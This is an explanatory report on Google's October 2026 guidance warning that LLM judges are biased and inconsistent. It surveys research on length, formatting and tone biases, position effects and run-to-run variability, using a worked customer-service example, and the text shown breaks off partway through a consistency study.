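# Google's October 2026 guidance on biased and unreliable LLM judges

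## Google's guidance and how an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that a developer prompts to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. For example, a company with a customer-service chatbot can send each reply to a second model with a list of requirements and get a verdict within seconds. Developers use these verdicts to choose between models, catch bad answers after release, and produce feedback for training new models. In guidance published in late October 2026, Google warned that LLM judges are biased and inconsistent and that they approve wrong or unsafe answers, and it set out a three-part method for auditing them.

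This account of Google's guidance relies on one report in the trade outlet IT Brief, Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), because searches did not find Google's own page.

According to Google, LLM judges favour long, confident-sounding answers even when those answers are inaccurate, and they give too much weight to grammar and formatting. They can change a verdict when the same two options appear in the opposite order. They may miss faulty or unsafe outputs at a high rate, and they may overrate text written by themselves or by models of the same family. Their scores can also vary between runs on the same text, because language models choose their words partly at random. Google points to published research to support these claims, but Lagonsin gives no figures and names no studies, so it is unclear how large each bias is and whether it affects the models of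 2026 or mainly older ones.

The audit first measures what Google calls internal stability. A team runs the same judge on the same output several times and calculates how much the scores vary. Next, the team compares the judge's verdicts with those of expert human reviewers, using statistics that correct for chance agreement. Finally, to avoid relying on a single judge, the team either gives each criterion to a separate evaluator or runs at least two different models on the same output and compares their assessments.

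Google also rejects the assumption, which many organisations make, that an AI evaluator is more objective than a human one. Lagonsin quotes the company as saying that "LLM judges are not objective arbiters of truth". The assumption is understandable because a judge applies the same prompt to every item and never gets tired, but it can also repeat the same error throughout. A model that favours long answers will favour them on every item, while the individual quirks of a dozen human reviewers may partly cancel out. Google's claim doesn't require people to be objective either. The second part of its audit takes expert human decisions as the standard for practical purposes, even though experts disagree among themselves. In practice, the claim means that a judge's score is a measurement with an unknown error until someone checks it.

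### One answer, judged two ways

Suppose an online shop answers its customers with a chatbot. A customer writes that a kettle bought three weeks ago has started to leak, and asks for the money back. The shop's policy allows a full refund on faulty goods within 30 days, with the shop paying for return postage. The chatbot replies:

> I'm so sorry to hear about your kettle! You are well within our 30-day window, so you qualify for a full refund. Please pack the kettle securely and send it to our returns centre at your own cost. We will refund you within five working days of its arrival.

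The reply is warm, clear and wrong about the postage. To have a judge check it, the shop's software first sends a second model a standing instruction about its role, such as to act as a strict reviewer of customer service. It then sends the customer's message, the returns policy, the chatbot's reply and a prompt along these lines:

> Evaluate the reply against the returns policy.
> PASS: every statement about refunds, deadlines and costs matches the policy, and the reply gives the customer a next step.
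> FAIL: any such statement contradicts the policy, or the next step is missing.
> Write a short rationale first, then the label.

The PASS and FAIL lines are the rubric, the written criteria and scale that the judge has to apply. The judge might return the rationale "The reply makes the customer pay return postage, but under the policy the shop pays", followed by the label FAIL. The software counts the label and stores the rationale so that people can look into the failure later.

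This arrangement follows the pattern in Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a lesson for web developers that predates the October guidance. The judge writes its rationale before its label because an LLM generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the label came first, the rationale could not influence it. Google fixes this order in the output format and tells developers that writing the rationale first can drastically improve accuracy. The lesson also recommends setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, at or near 0 for most judges. For reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, it recommends the default temperature and a high level of thinking.

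The judge can catch the postage error only because the shop put its policy in the prompt. No step in this process looks anything up, so without the policy the judge could rely only on general knowledge of how shops behave, and plenty of shops make customers pay for returns.

Much also depends on how narrowly the rubric defines success. Google warns against questions like "Is this motto good?", which leave "good" undefined. The lesson's example is an app that writes mottos and picks colours for companies, and one of its judges checks only whether a motto fits the brand. That judge's prompt includes a graded example of a motto for a weightlifting gym, "Lift big or be a loser." It gets a PASS because the gym asked for an aggressive tone, and a separate judge checks for toxicity. A PASS from the brand-fit judge therefore means only that the motto suits the brand, and a manager who took it for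 general approval could end up insulting the gym's customers.

This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives one answer and gives it a score or a label. The shop could instead ask for a number from 1 to 5, and the kettle reply might get a 2. Google recommends PASS or FAIL because, it says, both people and models tend to bunch numerical scores in the middle or inflate them.

The other common method is pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists these two as the typical modes of LLM judging. Say the shop is trying out a new version of its chatbot, and the new version answers the same customer like this:

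> Sorry about the kettle. You can have a full refund. Print the prepaid label from your order page and post the kettle back to us.

The judge now receives the first reply as response A and the second as response B. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* contains a complete prompt for this kind of task. It directs the judge to list the instructions in the user's request, rank them by importance, and check separately whether each response meets them. The judge then compares the factual correctness of the two responses, focusing on where they differ, and gives one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or the two are about the same. The prompt also forbids the judge to consider writing quality or style unless the user asked for it, which suggests that whoever wrote the prompt expected these to influence the judge otherwise.

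In the kettle example, a sound judge picks B because B gets the postage right. Both methods catch the error, but the pointwise verdict gives the shop a reason to stop the first reply from going out, while the pairwise verdict gives it a reason to prefer the new chatbot. The judge would also have picked B if both replies had been unacceptable and B had only been less bad. Pairwise comparison also makes the order of the answers a factor, though order has no bearing on quality.

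To check whether either verdict is right, the shop needs a human label, which is a human reviewer's verdict on the same item. A staff member reads the first reply, notices the postage, and marks it FAIL. With enough of these labels, the shop can work out how often the judge agrees with the staff and which kinds of reply they disagree on.

### Why companies use judges

Software teams have long tested programs by comparing the output with a known correct value. That works for a sum or a date, but the shop's chatbot could word a correct refund reply in thousands of ways. Older automatic metrics for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* notes that these metrics often fail to capture meaning and coherence. For example, "you pay the postage" and "we pay the postage" differ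 by one word but have opposite meanings. An LLM judge can detect that difference without a reference answer.

The other reason is volume. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the company's 21 automated evaluators, which check its products' output for student safety, tone, teaching value and structure. Reviewing a million messages at one minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

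Judges are also cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 models used as judges, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. At those prices, a million judgments with 1,000-token prompts cost between $150 and $5,000, plus a charge for the judge's output. Google Cloud gives much the same reasons for offering judges to its customers, describing human evaluation as expensive and slow.

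Most teams that use LLM judges still seem to keep people involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of teams that build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Of the respondents, 74 percent relied on human checking, 52 percent used LLM judges and 42 percent used rule-based tests; 39 percent combined judges with human checking. The researchers also interviewed individual teams, and every team that used a judge paired it with human review. In some of these teams, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is valuable because it can reveal confident mistakes by the judge that would otherwise go unnoticed.

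Quality control is only one use of LLM judges. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, developers also use their verdicts to rank models, select machine-written training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A judge's bias does more harm in reinforcement learning because it changes how the trained model behaves. If a judge overrates long replies, a quality report based on its scores will be misleading, but a model trained on those scores will learn to write long replies.

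### Where the method came from, and Google's part in it

Norman and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They also credit that paper with an early check on judges, swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes, so at least one item on Google's list is about as old as the method. Other researchers soon built evaluations on LLM judges, including G-Eval for machine-written text such as summaries, AlpacaEval for how well models follow instructions, and WildBench for requests from real users. Companies then adopted LLM judges too, and Norman and colleagues cite hundreds of documented deployments.

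Google has its own interest in the subject because it sells and promotes evaluation by LLM judges. Its cloud business offers an evaluation service that uses a Gemini model as the judge and lets customers adapt the prompts. Google has also released Stax, an experimental tool that helps developers replace casual impressions of a model with repeatable tests on their own data and criteria.

Google had urged caution about LLM judges before October 2026. Its *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* tells developers who have just built a judge that "you can't trust it yet". It has them collect 30 to 50 examples rated by people, and treats the judge as ready only when it consistently agrees with those ratings. For specialist subjects, Google's *Build an expert judge* recommends several human experts. Where there are three or more, the developer takes the majority verdict on each item as the truth, so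 at least one expert has often disagreed with the final label. The lesson also warns that near-perfect agreement may mean the task is too easy or the experts are oversimplifying.

Elsewhere in its advice to web developers, Google says that bias is built into evaluations, attributes it to the failings of the people who build the tests, and recommends regular audits. The October guidance emphasizes the judge models' own bias and gives developers a procedure for measuring it.

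### A test of 21 judges

The broadest recent check on several of Google's claims is an experiment by Norman and colleagues, who call it the largest systematic evaluation of LLM judges to date. Over five weeks in March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 general-purpose models. They count nine providers, but their list of models names ten. The oldest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, date from spring 2024. The newest, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had come out within the previous three months. Because the models vary in age, the experiment can show whether a bias that researchers found in older judges persists in newer ones.

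All the judging was pairwise, on three existing collections of test items:

- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers to open-ended requests, each with an expert's verdict that one answer is better or that the two tie.
- **JudgeBench** has 350 items from mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, with labels that record which answer is objectively correct.
- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs in which one answer carries the label "chosen" and the other "rejected".

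MT-Bench's labels reflect which answer experts preferred, while JudgeBench's reflect which answer is correct, even if the wrong one reads better. The kettle case is like JudgeBench, because the policy determines who pays the postage, whatever a reader thinks of the tone. The standard way of loading RewardBench for LLM judges always puts the chosen answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order at random.

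The researchers then measured agreement, consistency and bias. For agreement, they collected one verdict per item from each judge on all three collections and compared it with the human label. For consistency, they ran 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with the answers in both orders and caching switched off so that a repeated request produced a fresh verdict rather than a stored copy. For bias, they had all 21 judges compare the MT-Bench answers in both orders and checked whether the verdicts followed position or length.

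Some of Norman and colleagues' choices limit how far their results apply to a working system. They set the temperature to 0 throughout, which reduces random variation, so a team that runs its judge at a higher setting should expect less stable verdicts. For most of the models with built-in reasoning, they also turned reasoning off or cut it to a minimum. This kept the comparison even, but Google advises giving such judges a high level of thinking, and the researchers accept that reasoning could change the results. The items are all in English, and every judge used the same prompt template. Because that template calls for a comparison, the study did not directly measure judges that mark single replies PASS or FAIL, which is the kind Google's course teaches developers to build.

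## Length, formatting and confident tone

Google says LLM judges are swayed by surface qualities such as length, confident tone, grammar and formatting. Researchers have studied length the most, but a judge's preference for longer answers is easy to misread, because the longer answer may be better. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes two correct replies about the kettle. Both explain how to get the refund, but the longer one also says when the money will arrive. That makes it the better reply, and a human reviewer would probably pick it too.

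To isolate length bias, researchers change an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. They have a model pad the answer with restatements that add no information, then check whether the judge favours it more than the original. Because the facts are the same, any difference must come from the padding. Researchers can test formatting the same way, by comparing a version in plain prose with one that uses headings and bullet points. Both tests depend on the rewrite changing nothing else. A model told to pad an answer may add a useful explanation or make the text harder to follow, in which case the two versions also differ in quality.

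### Padded lists and length-controlled win rates

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in their 2023 paper. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, and put the reworded list above the original. A judge failed if it rated the repetitive version higher. Even then, the bias depended heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

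Length also distorted rankings of models. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports the share of comparisons the model wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer could easily raise this win rate by telling a model to be verbose. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9 percent of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to be verbose.

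Their remedy was to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the probability that a model beats the baseline on request *x* is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the general difference in quality between the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens the effect, so an extremely long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the request.

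Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all requests. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes more, θ is 0 and the length term might be 0.6. Leaving the difficulty term aside, that model wins about 65 percent of comparisons before the correction and 50 percent after it. In the experiment with GPT-4, the correction narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

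The regression doesn't separate padding from substance. If a model's long answers win because they contain more information, the regression counts part of that deserved advantage as an effect of length and removes it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for wordiness, describes later work that attributes most of the success of long answers to the extra information in them. The correction also applies to a model's overall win rate, so the shop can't use it to check whether length swayed the verdict on a particular reply.

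### Two studies of the same judges

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether verbosity bias still exists. Norman and colleagues used the MT-Bench comparisons to calculate the linear correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict for each of their 21 judges. The correlation was below 0.005 for 18 judges. The highest was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, which means that length accounts for about a hundredth of one percent of the variation in that judge's verdicts. They conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to put verbosity bias first when they use standard pairwise prompts. They also warn against generalising, because they used a single prompt template and one way of measuring the effect.

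*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges and found that three clearly preferred longer answers. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer and then an expanded version, on average 2.8 times as long. The expanded version was meant to add no facts, so the right verdict was a tie. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at -0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at -0.12.

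All five of these models are also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the disagreement probably comes from the measures. MT-Bench pairs are ordinary answers by different models, and one answer is often plainly better, so a judge that uses length only to break near-ties would rarely use it there. A correlation near zero is also slightly odd for a fair judge, because if longer answers in MT-Bench are better on average, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. The low figures could mean that length and quality are unrelated in this collection, or that the judges reward substance and punish padding to about the same degree, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

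Soumik's pairs are more sensitive to length bias because the two answers have equal content, which leaves little except length to decide on. For the same reason, they can't show how often length overturns a verdict between a good answer and a bad one. The sample is also small. Claude's -0.12 amounts to a surplus of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. In 16 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but the longer answer in them is the original rather than a padded version. Some readers might also prefer the added elaboration.

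Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length to check that the judges weren't just counting words. Here the longer answer was more complete, and the five judges preferred it in 88 to 100 percent of cases. So they recognised missing content, but the three with a strong preference for length also gave credit for filler. Both studies suggest that length seldom decides between answers of clearly different quality but can affect the choice between answers of similar quality, depending on the judge.

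### Newer judges punish padding

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are old by now. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a padding test on five 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o added for comparison. Each of their 500 items pairs a clear answer with a less clear one that reaches the same correct result. They padded each answer in turn and sent every original prompt twice so that they could subtract the verdicts that change by chance.

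GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when it was padded. The 2026 judges picked the padded worse answer 1 to 4 points less often, but they also picked the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when that was the one padded. They penalized wordy answers despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard length. A test that pads only worse answers would miss this bias, because penalizing padding in those cases favors the correct verdict.

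Whether the penalty is a bias is debatable. One of the padded answers, to a sum about the price of a pen, ends "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." A human reader might also find that tiresome. But the other answer was the one designed to be less clear, and it ended with "the pen's a dollar, dude". GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people check which was better after the padding. Still, Google's claim that judges favour length doesn't hold for these five models. For a team that uses one of them, the bigger risk is that good, thorough answers lose points for being wordy.

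### Formatting

In Soumik's study, formatting mattered more than length, or nearly as much, for four of the five judges. The test used 50 pairs with the same content, once in plain prose and once in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The Markdown version always came first in the original pairs, so Soumik added a mirrored copy of each and averaged the two orders. On the same scale as for length, the revised paper reports scores in favour of Markdown of +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, tested with two identical answers, was at most 0.04.

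The preference for Markdown was strongest for technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose it for every mathematics question, while on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. The judges may partly be rewarding readability, since headings and separate steps help more in a calculation than in a story.

To see whether people share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90 percent, Claude 83 percent, Llama 73 percent and GPT-4o 53 percent. Two readers, one of them the author, are a weak standard, and they agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs. That low agreement suggests that people have no strong preference between the two versions, while most of these judges strongly favored Markdown.

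*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger claim than Google's, that good formatting makes judges prefer wrong answers, and found little support for it. In 500 mathematics problems, the wrong solution had textbook-style step headings and a boxed result, while the right one was in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right solution in 97.6 percent of cases, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 95.2 percent and Google's small Gemma 4 26B in 91.2 percent. Yin and colleagues told the judges to focus on correctness, whereas Soumik's basic prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. Formatting therefore seems to matter most when correctness doesn't determine which answer is better, or when the prompt doesn't tell the judge to focus on it.

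Less evidence supports Google's claim about grammar. None of these experiments adds only grammatical mistakes to a correct answer, so they can't show whether judges give grammar too much weight.

### What brought judges closer to human verdicts

Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, including the plain prompt. Others were showing the answers in both orders, scoring five criteria from a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, supplying a reference answer, and several ways of pooling verdicts. The most successful was a combined method in which the judge works through the rubric step by step, repeats this with the answers swapped, and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table gives the percentage agreement with the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

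| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combination's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points) remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude's gain of about 7 points from step-by-step reasoning is significant in Soumik's regression analysis but not in a simpler paired test. With 400 items, the study could reliably detect only improvements of 4 to 5 points or more, so the flat results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't rule out a small benefit. Cost also favors the combination. With it, Gemini 2.5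 Flash got the highest agreement in the study at about a tenth of a cent per item, a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

Soumik's other figures don't support the idea that agreement rose because the judges became less biased. With the combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for longer answers grew from +0.24 to +0.36, and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Claude's slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones, and its preference for Markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the Markdown preference, to +0.49 for Claude and +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave GPT-4o, which had been neutral on length, a +0.26 preference for longer answers.

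Ties explain part of the improvement. Human reviewers called 24 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons a tie, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude called only 3 or 4 percent a tie. Declaring a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers brings its rate closer to the human one. The same rule lowers scores when one answer is clearly right. On 200 items from LLMBar, a collection that pairs a good answer with an attractive but worse one, asking in both orders lowered GPT-4o's score by about 11 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.5 and Llama's by 6.5. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on these items and raised Claude's score from 74 to 87 percent.

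### Confident and wrong

Earlier work on tone mostly concerned hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges, including GPT-4o, on answers containing phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. The judges tended to mark such answers down, especially when the phrases expressed doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), all seven models tested scored hedged versions of job-interview answers lower than confident versions, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, scoring the hedged version 2.44 and the confident version 3.74. However, neither version was wrong, and an employer might want to reward confidence in an interview.

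The judging prompt also affects how much tone counts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far verdicts shifted towards it. The shift was at most 2 percentage points with the most resistant prompt, 4 to 11 with an ordinary one, and 8 to 14 with one whose rubric included qualities such as fluency and authority. A rubric can therefore worsen this bias if it includes qualities that assertive wording can imitate.

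Yin and colleagues come closest to testing what Google describes, a judge choosing a confident wrong answer over a right one. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and had a model rewrite the wrong answers to sound certain and the right ones to sound tentative. One wrong answer reads "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent.

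Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same questions before the rewriting, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with tone. On these questions, confidence therefore misled Claude in at most 1 percent of cases and the other two judges in at most 8 percent. The rewriting may also have been milder than intended, since the paper's example of a correct answer labelled as hedged states without qualification that nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that confident errors mislead judges.

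Invented sources misled the judges much more. When the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions and the right ones sounded casual, Claude's accuracy fell to 78.8 percent, gpt-oss-120b's to 71.2 and Gemma's to 51.0, which is close to chance. Lukassen and colleagues found the reverse in their five 2026 judges, which were less likely to choose an answer with fake citations, whether it was the better or the worse one. The citations in that study were easier to distrust because they stood in brackets after the answer, and one credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about birds leaving the nest. Yin and colleagues worked theirs into the sentence. They also told the judge not to explain its choice, while Lukassen and colleagues had it write a short explanation first.

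Emotional tone affected the same five judges even more. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding a fake citation to the better answer made the 2026 judges choose it 32 to 39 percentage points less often, and rewriting it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice made them choose it 55 to 77 points less often. Some of the penalty for tone is probably fair, since an angry explanation of a sum is a worse explanation, and the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. But a judge meant to check a customer-service chatbot's facts could fail a correct reply because it sounds too cheerful.

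### What a team can do

A team can start by running a padding test on its own material, because the direction of the bias varies between judges and nearly all the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons. For a PASS or FAIL judge like the shop's, the team would pad replies that staff have already labelled, without adding information, and have someone check the rewrites. The judge is biased towards length if padded failures start to pass, and against it if padded good replies start to fail. The team should also resubmit the unpadded replies, as Lukassen and colleagues did, to see how many verdicts change without any padding.

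When comparing two chatbots, the team can count only pairs of answers that are similar in length and see whether the same chatbot still wins. This is simple, but it discards data, and the remaining pairs may come from easy requests that both chatbots answer briefly. The regression of Dubois and colleagues keeps all the pairs but removes some deserved credit for completeness. If either method changes the ranking, the sensible next step is to have people read a sample of the pairs where the longer answer won.

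Converting both answers to plain text before giving them to the judge is a more direct remedy for formatting bias. Soumik recommends this but didn't test it. It removes differences in markup, so it should counter a preference for headings and bullets. It doesn't address polished wording, and it is a poor choice where layout is part of the answer, as with code or tables.

Telling the judge to ignore a quality is the easiest measure, but it did almost nothing to reduce bias from length and formatting. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that named and described the bias. They also tried a self-critique, in which the judge reviews its first verdict for that bias and then decides again. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge chose the right answer.

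| Wrong answer is | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Longer | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Longer | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Better formatted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Better formatted | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Better formatted | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
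| More confident | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| More confident | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| More confident | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Warnings helped against confident tone in the two weaker judges. They worked best against fake citations, raising Claude's accuracy from 78.8 to 90.6 percent and Gemma's from 51.0 to 74.8. Self-critique helped in every row of the table, most of all with Gemma and long answers. It takes two further calls per item, and part of its benefit may have little to do with bias. Under the ordinary prompt the judge had to answer without explanation, so the critique was also its first chance to write out its reasoning. On a mathematics problem, that could be enough to expose the wrong answer. Naming the bias still mattered for length. When Yin and colleagues told Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without saying which, its accuracy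 on long wrong answers reached only 94.8 percent.

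## Repeated runs and reordered options

The first part of Google's audit checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same input again. If the shop's judge fails the kettle reply on Monday, it should fail the identical reply on Tuesday. Test-retest reliability measures this consistency. But a judge can also repeat a verdict for a bad reason, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Repeated runs can't reveal that preference because they keep the answers in the same order, so a team also has to swap them.

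### Why scores vary

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose the shop's judge has read a borderline reply and gives the label PASS a probability of 55 percent and FAIL 45 percent. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from these probabilities as they are, so the reply fails in about 45 of 100 runs. At any other temperature *T*, it first adjusts them:

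$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes roughly 60 to 40, and as the temperature approaches 0, the judge returns PASS every time. If the judge writes its rationale first, chance also affects the rationale. One run may start with the friendly tone and another with the postage, and the label tends to follow from what the rationale has already covered. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

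Even at temperature 0, a model that runs on a provider's servers isn't fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same sum can come out slightly different when the additions happen in another order. That order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

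Both effects matter most on borderline items. A judge that gives FAIL a probability of 99.9 percent will almost never change its verdict at any usual temperature. How stable a judge looks therefore depends partly on how many borderline items the test contains.

### A multi-pass check

To measure stability, the shop takes a sample of real replies, including some that its staff found hard to grade. It sends each one to the judge several times, with the same prompt and temperature that it uses in production and with caching switched off. For each reply, it then calculates the variance of the scores,

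$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}(x_r-\bar{x})^2$$

where *n* is the number of runs, *x* with the subscript *r* is the score in run *r*, and *x* with a bar is the mean. Because the shop acts on verdicts rather than scores, it also counts flipped verdicts, meaning the share of runs that disagree with the majority. In this invented example, the judge scores replies from 1 to 5, and a reply needs at least a 4 to pass.

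| Reply about | Scores in five runs | Mean | Variance | Flipped verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking kettle | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Late parcel | 5, 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Missing lid | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Unwanted gift | 5, 2, 5, 1, 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 40% |

The parcel and lid replies have the same variance, but only the lid reply's scores cross the pass mark, so the shop would miss this difference if it looked only at variance. The lid and gift replies have the same mean and the same share of flipped verdicts, but the gift reply's scores jump between the ends of the scale, as if the judge were applying two different rules.

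A simpler summary is exact consistency, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines as the percentage of answers that get the same score in every run. In the example it is 25 percent, since only the kettle reply's score never changes. A team should consider how many scores the scale allows when interpreting this figure, because scores from 0 to 100 have much more room to vary between runs than a PASS or FAIL verdict.

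Small variations in a judge's scores can still change which output wins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a test on 39 tables, each with eight versions from successive rounds of revision. The judge scored every version three times. All three scores were equal for 68.6 percent of the versions, and the average gap between the highest and lowest score was only 2.58 points, though one gap reached 25. But the same version or versions scored highest in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables. A developer who picked the best version from one run would often have picked a different one from the next.

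A judge's average score over many items varies less between runs than its score for a single item. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had its judge score 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But they were about as wide as the usual gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

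Repeats on a single day can't show what happens when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. The shop could keep a small set of old replies and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals.

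### The Coin Flip study

Most studies repeat a judgment three to five times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each one 50 times, using 29 questions on subjects from coding to ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, both chosen to be good. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1. They compared the two answers 50 times in random order, and also scored each answer on its own 50 times from 1 to 10.

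On average, 13.6 percent of the pairwise verdicts on a question went against the majority verdict. Two runs disagree more often than that, because either one can give the minority verdict. If a judge splits 80 to 20 on a question, two runs differ 32 percent of the time.

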